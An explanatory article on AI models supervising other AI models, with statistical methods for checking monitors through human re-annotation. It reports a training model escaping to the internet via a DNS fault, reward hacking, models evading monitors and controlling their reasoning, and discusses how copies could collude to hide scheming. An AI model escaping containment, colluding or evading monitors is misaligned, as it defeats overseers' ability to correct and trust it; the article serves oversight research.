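# Can AI systems be trusted to supervise other AI systems? Human re-annotation as a check

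## What AI supervisors do and why people distrust them

An AI supervisor is a model that grades, filters or monitors the output or actions of another model. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on very large collections of writing and produce text, computer code and commands. The companies that build them generate far more of this output than their employees can read, so they have other models read much of it. A supervisor that scores answers is called a judge, and one that watches an agent is called a monitor. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

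Critics compare using AI to supervise AI to a fox guarding a henhouse. The supervisor usually has the same kind of training as the model it supervises, and sometimes it is the same model, so it may share that model's faults or let them pass. One way to check is to have people relabel a sample of the material and count how often they disagree with the supervisor. How much this check can settle depends on the supervisor's job and on exactly what the critics fear.

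### Training, testing and use

In training, an AI supervisor's scores can become the reward. The model being trained writes an answer, the supervisor scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring errors do lasting damage because if the supervisor gives high scores to confident wrong answers, the model learns to produce them.

In testing, a judge grades the answers of a finished model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set this up. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. An incorrect grade does not change the tested model, but it may lead a developer to release the wrong model.

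A monitor watches an AI agent at work and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks wrong. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors during training and evaluation as well as deployment. A monitor can miss a real problem, such as a break-in, or raise a false alarm that someone then spends hours investigating.

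### One transcript, from the agent to a reviewer

A transcript is the record of what an agent saw, wrote and did during a task. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet by exploiting a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. On 29 October OpenAI described an expanded version of this system, with four layers that show the route such a transcript would now take.

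The layer that uses the least compute consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity rather than its text. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms, and that a random 5% of the activity they don't flag still goes on to the next layer. Transcripts from frontier training runs skip the probes and go straight to a reviewer model. At the end of each turn, the reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

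If the reviewer model flags the transcript, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's earlier history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes one more automated step for sensitive work, in which the system compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams. In the September case, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

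The human reviewer comes last and sees only what several models have passed on. If the reviewer model clears a transcript by mistake, no step in this chain sends it to a person. The random 5% sample is a sensible precaution against blind spots in the probes, but it also goes to a model.

### How models took over from human labellers

People did this work first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a "preference model" on those comparisons, and that model scores new answers during training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that this method typically uses tens of thousands of human labels. They also pointed out that the reward already came from a model, not directly from a person.

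Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then removed people from one more step, labelling replies for harmfulness. They wrote about ten principles in ordinary language. A model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised each reply using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Training on the rewritten replies produced a less harmful model, which wrote pairs of replies to further prompts. A model then chose the reply in each pair that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced the human labels.

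People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also compared the assistants and preferred the new one to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues had first tested whether models could do the labelling. On 221 pairs of replies that the researchers had ranked themselves, models picked the better reply well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. On the combined set, the larger models came close to preference models trained on human labels, provided they reasoned step by step first.

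Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in 2023. They wrote 80 open-ended questions, had experts and members of the public vote on which chatbot answered better, and compared the votes with the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The method has since spread well beyond chatbot rankings. *FairJudge* (2026) treats it as an established tool both for evaluating models and for training them on preferences, and lists several models built solely to judge.

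Monitors for agents came later. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that one language model could catch another cheating at coding tasks by reading the other's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The cheating was often easy to spot because the model had written down its plan, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, by spring 2026 OpenAI had been running a monitor on its own coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of transcripts.

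Developers turned to AI supervisors partly because human review is expensive and too slow for the volume of output. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Bai and colleagues wanted to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time, and also to make their assistant less evasive. OpenAI argued in 2025 that manual monitoring of agents "almost certainly won't scale", and gave the example of a person trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

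The volume has since grown a great deal. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing them would have taken about 17,000 people working full time that month. Human reviewers would also have been too slow, since Anthropic's monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds.

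### The fox and the henhouse

Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University and writes mainly about government, broadly favours AI auditors, but in *AI auditing AI* he asks who would audit them. He argues that two models trained on similar data may repeat each other's biases, and that managers may trust a system too readily because another system has certified it. He also warns that self-auditing could create a conflict of interest unless there are independent outside auditors. He still concludes that people cannot keep up unaided and that AI auditors may prove essential, with humans making the final decisions.

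In an interview with Brodsky in *Who watches the AI watchers?*, IBM researcher Kush Varshney compared models that evaluate themselves to a microphone held close to a speaker, where the loop amplifies any noise. The comparison fits training best, because the supervisor's errors flow back into a model. It fits a monitor that only raises alarms much less well.

The proverb combines two separate complaints. The first is that a supervisor may be mistaken, labelling a bad transcript as good because it misreads the evidence, lacks the knowledge, or has the same blind spot as the agent. This includes a monitor that a clever agent has fooled. The second is that a supervisor may be unwilling to report, returning a clean verdict even though it has identified the bad behaviour. "Unwilling" here describes what the model does and assumes nothing about an inner life. In the September case, a mistaken monitor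 would have taken the DNS requests for routine traffic, while an unwilling one would have recognised the escape and reported nothing.

Bai and colleagues considered both problems in 2022. They thought AI supervision might work for very powerful systems if the supervisor's ability kept pace with that of the model it supervised and the supervisor stayed aligned with human goals. A supervisor makes mistakes when it falls behind in ability and may stop reporting if it loses its alignment.

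An AI supervisor can be misled by the answers it grades. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted them in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of the questions when asked separately. With a reference solution to grade against, the failures fell to 3 in 20. These errors can be explained without supposing that GPT-4 was covering for another model, and comparing its verdicts with known answers was enough to reveal them.

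Unwillingness is much harder to test for. A supervisor could label ten thousand ordinary transcripts correctly and have excellent average accuracy, yet be lenient only in rare, serious cases, with copies of itself, or when it sees no sign of a test. To detect this, researchers have to run experiments in which they plant known misbehaviour, keep it constant, and vary who appears to have committed it or what a report would lead to. A supervisor's reasoning can also provide evidence if it mentions an offence that the verdict leaves out.

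Some findings don't fit clearly under either complaint. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were too limited to establish a bias. Even firm evidence of a bias would not show whether the judge was protecting its own work or favouring a familiar style. Either way, the judge would be too lenient on the supervised model.

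The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. It left open whether models trained to support oversight, for instance by being honest, will still do so outside the training environment. This doubt is much more about whether an AI supervisor is willing to do its job than about whether it makes ordinary mistakes.

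### Labelling a sample again

An annotation is a label that a person or model gives an item by following written instructions, called a rubric. In re-annotation, people label a sample of the items that the AI supervisor has already labelled. They must not see the supervisor's labels, because people tend to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny.

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts from coding agents in a month. Under its rubric, an agent breaks the rules if it opens a system that its task does not cover. The monitor flags 100 transcripts. Employees then use the same rubric to label those 100, mixed with 500 drawn at random from the 9,900 that the monitor passed. They find rule-breaking in 80 of the flagged transcripts and 2 of the other 500.

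*Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are bad, here 80 out of 100. *Recall* is the share of bad items that the monitor flagged, which has to be estimated. Two bad transcripts in a sample of 500 unflagged ones suggest about 40 among all the unflagged transcripts, so the monitor caught roughly 80 of 120, or two thirds. With only two bad transcripts in the sample, this estimate is uncertain, and the true number of missed cases could plausibly be ten or a hundred. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but people who distrust AI supervisors are worried about low recall, which a company can't detect if it rechecks only the flagged items.

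Other checks measure recall only partly. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that employees noticed, but it is weak evidence about the rest. A random sample of unflagged transcripts can also include cases that nobody had noticed.

*Drift* is a change over time in how well the supervisor's labels match the intended standard. It can happen when a company swaps the model behind the judge (Zheng and colleagues expected single-answer scores to shift in that case) or when agents take on work the rubric wasn't written to cover. In the example, the employees would draw a fresh sample every month. If precision fell from 80% to 60% under the same rubric, they would have reason to suspect the monitor, though a different mix of tasks or reviewers who had become stricter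 could also cause the drop.

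## The theoretical case for and against models supervising models

### Shared blind spots

People who distrust AI supervisors usually point out that developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. If a model's mistakes come largely from its training, two models with similar training will often make the same ones, so the supervisor will miss many of the mistakes it would have made itself.

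The premises are plausible, and researchers have since measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared mistakes among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. But the argument implies only that models share mistakes more often than they would by chance. Whether a second model is still worth running depends on the size of that difference.

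Suppose two checks each miss a share p of the bad items. If their misses are unrelated, both checks miss p × p of the items. If their misses tend to fall on the same items, the share is larger. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, φ (phi), which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same items. To calculate φ, take the share that both miss, subtract the p² that chance alone would give, and divide by p(1 − p), the largest excess possible. Rearranging gives:

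share that both miss = p² + φp(1 − p)

If each check misses 10% of bad transcripts, p² is 1% and p(1 − p) is 9%. At φ = 0.5, both checks miss the same 5.5%, which is 1% plus half of 9%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 bad transcripts, of which each check misses 100.

| Correlation of misses (φ) | Transcripts that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
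|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 (1.9%) | 81% |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 45% |
| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0% |

The second check costs the same in every row and is equally accurate on its own. It helps most when it errs on different items from the first check, because it can then catch the errors that the first one missed.

A company can't work out φ by counting how often two monitors agree. If both pass a transcript, they may both be right or both be wrong. Someone has to know the correct label, either because researchers planted the violation or because people have read the transcript.

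### Copies that protect copies

A supervisor may also be unwilling to report misbehaviour. Suppose an agent is scheming, meaning that it appears to cooperate with its developers while working towards an aim they would reject. A copy of that agent has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. The copy therefore has the same aim and, as the monitor, will approve the agent's transcript.

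The last step is the weak one, because two copies of a model can share a disposition without having any reason to help each other. If the model is disposed to finish whatever task it is given, by cheating if necessary, the agent will cheat at coding and the monitor will try to do well at monitoring. The monitor has a motive to protect the agent only if both are working towards something beyond their own tasks, such as keeping their model in use. It also has to keep that motive out of its written reasoning, or at least hide it from whoever reads that reasoning.

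In March 2026 an OpenAI researcher discussed this problem on an online forum, after describing how GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored the company's internal coding agents. A commenter asked why the latest model wouldn't decide not to report itself if it started scheming, and added that companies monitor AI systems because they don't trust them.

The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but still favoured, on balance, relying mainly on the most powerful models. This was partly because the main fault OpenAI had seen was an excessive focus on completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also ran several different monitors, including older models, over every transcript. The commenter liked this combination of better new models and older models that differed from them. Another participant doubted that older models would be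 cheaper, and noted that small models trained to imitate large ones might have picked up their faults.

The researcher's defence fits the misbehaviour OpenAI had found. But OpenAI had found much of it with the monitors the commenter was asking about, and a monitor that hid its copies' misbehaviour would have left an equally reassuring record. The older monitors help because they give a second reading that doesn't depend on the newest model. The fault in question also includes *seeming* to complete the task, so a monitor with that fault could produce a thorough-looking report without having checked very much.

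A milder version of the argument assumes no scheming, only that a judge may give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. Researchers have looked for this bias in experiments. It matters most when the judge scores quality. It matters less when a monitor applies a specific rule, such as one against opening systems outside the agent's task, because the decision depends less on stylistic preference.

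A low average correlation could also conceal loyalty between copies. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 bad transcripts contain deliberate sabotage and that two copies both stay silent about all 10. On the other 990, they each miss 9%, independently. Each copy then misses about 10% overall, and φ is only about 0.09, close to the second row of the table. A company would conclude from that figure that the two monitors were nearly independent, even though both had missed every case of sabotage.

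### Who supervises the supervisor

Shark's question about who would audit the AI auditors leads to a regress. Nobody should rely on a supervisor until something trustworthy has checked it. If another AI supervisor does the checking, that one needs to be checked too, and so does the next. A chain of only AI supervisors therefore never gives anyone grounds to trust it.

The regress argument is valid, but it shows only that the chain of supervision must end in something other than another unchecked model. That could be a violation that researchers planted, a software test, a reference solution, or a person reading a sample. People make mistakes too, so a sceptic could extend the regress to them, but would then also have to reject financial audits and peer review.

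Models in the middle of the chain can still be useful despite the regress. If each one misses 10% of bad transcripts and their misses are independent, 1% get past two of them and 0.1% get past three. Anyone who can tolerate that error rate can stop adding models, provided there is evidence that the misses are independent.

Adding models helps much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose every model misses the same 5.3% of bad transcripts, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each model still misses 10% overall, and the correlation between any two models' misses is 0.5, as in the third row of the table. Two models together miss 5.5% of bad transcripts. A third lowers this to 5.3%, and a hundred more would hardly change it.

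Adding layers of supervision addresses the problem of who supervises the supervisor only if the layers have different blind spots. The same is true of the human reviewer at the end of the chain, who can find a blind spot the models share only by checking transcripts that every model passed.

### Checking is often easier than doing

Most people can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a few seconds, but they need much longer to find those two factors when given only 8,051. A computer can multiply numbers hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors from the product in any reasonable time.

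Supporters of AI supervision argue from cases like this that judging a result often takes less ability than producing one. Since a supervisor only has to judge, they conclude that a model can supervise another that is as capable as itself, or even somewhat more capable.

The first premise is safest where the result comes with its own proof, as the factors do. Formal mathematical proofs and programs with a complete set of tests are similar. Much of what agents do is harder to check. A research report can contain a subtle error that takes an expert days to find, and OpenAI's example of 10,000 lines of complex code suggests that reading code can be nearly as hard as writing it.

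A monitor that flags a transcript can identify the offending step, which a reviewer can then check. A pass is harder to check because it implies that no step broke the rules, so the reviewer has no particular step to examine. The argument that checking is easy therefore supports a monitor's precision much better than its recall.

A model that is able to check an answer may still fail to do so. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to some maths questions that it could solve itself. The answers it was judging seem to have misled it. An agent that produces persuasive wrong answers would exploit the same weakness, whether or not anyone had trained it to.

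*Monitoring Monitorability* provides some direct evidence on weaker supervisors. The evidence concerns "monitorability", which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The paper reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when the researchers let it compute for longer, and that the benefit was larger when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped. These results show that a supervisor can partly compensate for being weaker, but not that it can compensate enough, particularly when the agent is trying to evade it.

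### What a supervisor can see

A misbehaving agent has to do its task without leaving signs of the misbehavior. The monitor only has to judge whether the agent misbehaved, and it can read the whole record. If the agent can't fully control what goes into that record, the monitor will sometimes see evidence the agent would have preferred to hide. This is probably the best argument for AI supervision, because it applies even when the agent is more capable than the monitor.

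Chain-of-thought monitoring is the main example. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning worked far better than watching only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. An earlier paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, described the method as promising but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

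How fragile this is depends on whether models can control what they write while reasoning. Researchers test this with harmless instructions, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The OpenAI researcher in the forum discussion also relied on this lack of control, expecting monitors to notice a model planning to evade them because the model couldn't keep the plan out of its reasoning.

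That expectation was soon out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These three results are comparable with each other and show a steep rise. They aren't directly comparable with the March result, because the tests used shorter reasoning, of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), which is easier to control. Following an instruction in a test is also different from hiding something unprompted.

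Giving a monitor more information can make it worse at catching violations. In a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra read records in which the related model GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of these violations when it saw the actions without the full reasoning, and 51% when it saw both. OpenAI's published account of the test doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning.

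This is a single comparison in a simulated setting, and it conflicts with the general finding that reasoning helps. It still suggests an easy precaution, which is to have one monitor judge the actions before any monitor reads the agent's explanation.

### Choosing a supervisor

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. The supervisor can be a copy of the agent's own model, an older or weaker model, a model from another developer, or several of these at once. The company can also decide what the supervisor reads and which instructions it follows. Supporters can therefore fairly reply to the blind-spot argument that a developer can build a supervisor that differs from the agent, though it is hard to know whether it differs in the ways that matter.

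A copy of the agent's model is the simplest supervisor to arrange. It can follow difficult work as well as the agent can, and the transcripts never leave the company. What it misses won't perfectly match the agent's faults, since reading a finished transcript under a rubric differs from acting. But the blind-spot argument and the worry about copies both apply most strongly to this choice, and it makes little sense as the only check.

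An older or weaker model gives up some ability in exchange for being different. Whether the trade pays depends on how different it is. When two checks have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the main monitor misses 10% of bad transcripts. If the company adds an equally good monitor whose misses correlate with the main monitor's at φ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If it instead adds an older model that misses 30%, with φ = 0.1, 4.4% get past both, so the older model is the better addition even though it misses more on its own. This advantage disappears if the older model's φ rises above about 0.18. Age alone doesn't keep φ below that, because an older model from the same company may have learned from much of the same data.

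*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more similar as the models become more capable, and warned that this could undermine panels of AI judges. This gives some reason to keep using weaker models as supervisors. But a weaker model, such as an older one, may fail to understand what a much stronger agent is doing, and may miss so much that its independence is of very little use.

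A supervisor from another developer doesn't share the agent's weights, which removes the most direct reason to fear that it would protect a copy of itself. But models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure can't be used directly in the formulas above, because it measures the size and direction of forecasting errors, not whether a monitor missed something. Still, it is a reason not to assume that φ is near zero just because the supervisor came from another company.

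Outside models may also be denied access to the reasoning they would supervise. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, and that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A developer may have commercial reasons for such a rule, but it excludes the supervisors most likely to differ from the model being supervised.

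With several supervisors, the company also has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, only 0.1% of bad transcripts get through, but 10,000 harmless ones produce about 300 false alarms. If two of the three must flag a transcript, there are only about 3 false alarms, but 2.8% of bad transcripts get through. Where a single miss could be disastrous, the lower miss rate is probably worth the extra false alarms. If the monitors tend to miss the same transcripts, the benefit is smaller under either rule.

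In March, OpenAI's researcher described using strong monitors for most of the monitoring and older ones for a second reading, which is a sensible response to these trade-offs. Changing what the supervisor reads may help more than changing the supervising model. Comparing a transcript with network records can reveal that an agent's account of events is false, without relying on a second language model to detect a falsehood that the first one missed.

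### How long current methods may last

All of these arguments depend on what models are like now. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded that the conditions today's oversight depends on are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and other organisations, along with a literature review and their own analysis.

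In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI judges that current oversight techniques largely work and lists the properties they depend on. Models reason in text that people can read, have a limited ability to game evaluations, and represent information internally in ways that researchers can partly interpret. The institute calls these properties contingent and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Taylor personally described the present state of things as "pretty decent", but noted that problems the model itself is unaware of are usually much harder to catch.

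The experts disagreed about whether developers will move to models that reason entirely in their internal state, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring impossible. They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would then be enough to prevent harm. The report treats action monitoring as a minimum safeguard, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but insufficient by itself. It considers methods that examine a model's internal activity a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

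Seven months later the institute published measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A model's writing gives a monitor less information when the model can work out more without it.

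In a simulated environment with their safeguards off, recent models also evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when it had access only to their actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. But according to 凤凰网, the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same view. The paper studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up, though it called both measures imperfect. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, whereas the study The Decoder covered in March found that one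 form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced that control. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a reassuring result from one training method will hold for the next.

The blogger thezvi is more pessimistic than the institute. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he argues that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. He bases this partly on OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage attempts. The evidence supports a decline in the value of monitoring more clearly than a collapse.

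UK AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties relevant to oversight, so some decline of this kind could go unnoticed. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model may have behaved better, or the monitors may have become worse at spotting its misbehaviour, and we can't tell which from the number of flags alone.

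## How human re-annotation measures a supervisor and detects drift

Re-annotation can show whether a fall in the number of flags comes from better agents or a worse monitor, because reviewers also read transcripts that the monitor passed. Reviewers should find fewer bad transcripts in that group if the agents have improved, and more if the monitor has got worse.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

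The company first sets a rubric that settles most cases and includes examples of borderline ones. The reviewers and the monitor must both use this rubric, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect different instructions. Reviewers also need practice. For *Judge's Verdict*, the chipmaker NVIDIA's study of AI judges, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had reviewers study worked examples and then complete a pilot of 350 tasks. Reviewers had to reach 80% accuracy in the pilot before starting the real labelling.

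Next the company draws two random samples, one from the flagged transcripts and one from the rest. If a monitor flags 1% of transcripts, a single random sample of 2,200 would contain only about 22 flagged ones, which is too few to estimate precision well. The company should draw both samples after the monitor records its labels, so the monitor can't treat the sampled transcripts differently.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Netflix, where an AI judge checks the short explanations shown with recommended titles. Each week the researchers sampled about 300 explanations from three groups: those the judge passed the first time, those it passed after a rewrite, and those the system dropped. They kept the sampling scheme fixed so that results were comparable from week to week, and sampled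 more heavily from newer titles, where they thought drift was most likely.

To hide the monitor's verdicts from the reviewers, the company shuffles flagged and unflagged transcripts together and removes any comments the monitor left.

A second reviewer labels some of the transcripts without seeing the first reviewer's labels. This shows how often reviewers disagree with one another, which the company needs to know before it can interpret their disagreements with the monitor. Second readings matter most when violations are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand will report about two violations in 2,000 harmless transcripts, and the company would count both as misses by the monitor. A second reviewer should therefore reread every apparent miss, and also a random sample of the transcripts the first reviewer passed, because rereading only the apparent misses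 could lower the number of misses but never raise it.

The reviewers also need a way to settle disputes. Kong and colleagues had at least three people rate each explanation and used the majority label. A senior reviewer could instead decide and write down which part of the rubric supports the decision. If the rubric doesn't cover the case, the company should amend it before the next round and record the date. Changing it halfway through a sample would leave the sample labeled under two different rules.

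### From the sample to the whole

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts in a month and flags 1,000. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged transcripts and find that 150 are bad. They also label 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts and find 2 bad ones.

Each transcript in the flagged sample stands for 5 flagged transcripts (1,000 ÷ 200), and each one in the unflagged sample stands for 49.5 (99,000 ÷ 2,000). The monitor therefore caught about 150 × 5 = 750 bad transcripts and missed about 2 × 49.5 = 99. Precision and recall follow:

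precision = bad transcripts flagged ÷ all transcripts flagged = 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75%

recall = bad transcripts flagged ÷ all bad transcripts = 750 ÷ (750 + 99) = 88%

The weights make a large difference. Pooling the reviewed transcripts without them would give 150 bad transcripts caught and 2 missed, a recall of almost 99%.

A month later the monitor again flags 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers again confirm 150 of the 200 they check. But this time they find 8 bad transcripts among 2,000 unflagged ones, which implies about 396 misses in total.

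| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 750 | 750 |
| Harmless, flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Bad, not flagged | 99 | 396 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 98,901 | 98,604 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 88% | 65% |
| Raw agreement with reviewers | 99.65% | 99.35% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The monitor now misses about a third of the bad transcripts, up from an eighth. Someone who looked only at the flags wouldn't notice, because their number and precision haven't changed. Raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which the monitor and the reviewers give the same label, has barely changed either, because almost all transcripts are harmless. A monitor that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers on 99.15% of transcripts in the first month.

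Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the first month the monitor passed 99% of transcripts, and the reviewers' labels imply that 99.15% were harmless. Two labellers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 98.17% of transcripts. Kappa is therefore (0.9965 − 0.9817) ÷ (1 − 0.9817), or about 0.81. In the second month it is about 0.70.

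Kappa shows the decline better than raw agreement does, but it still makes the second month look better than it was. Han and colleagues use a common scale that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect". By that scale, agreement was still substantial in a month when the monitor missed a third of the bad transcripts. Kappa also treats misses and false alarms alike, though the company may care far more about misses. The company should therefore report recall and precision as well.

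For judges that give scores, companies sometimes report a correlation with human scores, which can hide a judge that consistently scores too low or too high. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that marks every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores rise and fall with theirs, so the correlation is 0.95, but kappa is only 0.45. Such a judge could still rank answers well, but it would fail many that people would pass.

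### How many transcripts people must read

The 88% recall estimate depends on just two bad transcripts. The exact 95% confidence interval for finding 2 in 2,000 is about 0.012% to 0.36%, or 12 to about 360 bad transcripts among the 99,000, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 68% to 98%. Precision is also uncertain, because reviewers read only 200 flags, but varying the number of bad transcripts caught across its own 95% interval moves the recall estimate by only about one percentage point either way.

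For the second month, the same calculation gives a range for recall of about 49% to 81%, which overlaps with the first month's range. Comparing the two months directly is also inconclusive. If the true miss rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8 about 11% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.11). The company therefore can't rule out chance as the cause of the 23-percentage-point fall in estimated recall.

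That is a reason to look further rather than dismiss the result. If reviewers had read 4,000 unflagged transcripts each month and found 4 bad ones one month and 16 the next, the p-value would be about 0.01. By the standard formula, reviewers would need to read about 4,300 unflagged transcripts a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 700 hours a month, which is full-time work for more than four people.

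A sample with no misses also leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is bad, the chance of drawing n and finding no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean sample of n transcripts shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For a clean sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%, or about 150 missed transcripts, so recall could still be as low as 83%. The company would need to check about 7,500 unflagged transcripts and find no misses to show that recall was at least 95%.

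Lawyers and librarians have the same problem when they want to know how many relevant documents a search has missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to estimate recall by sampling the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately. It warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones, and so wrongly suggest that recall is perfect.

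Reviewers can find more misses per hour if the company directs them to the transcripts where misses are most likely. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks the verdicts of a panel of AI judges by risk without using human labels. A verdict counts as riskier if the panel was divided, if a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict, or if the result changes when the two answers being compared swap places. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the panel was wrong about 23% of the time overall, but only 6% of the time in the half that the method ranked safest. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the figures were 34% and 20%.

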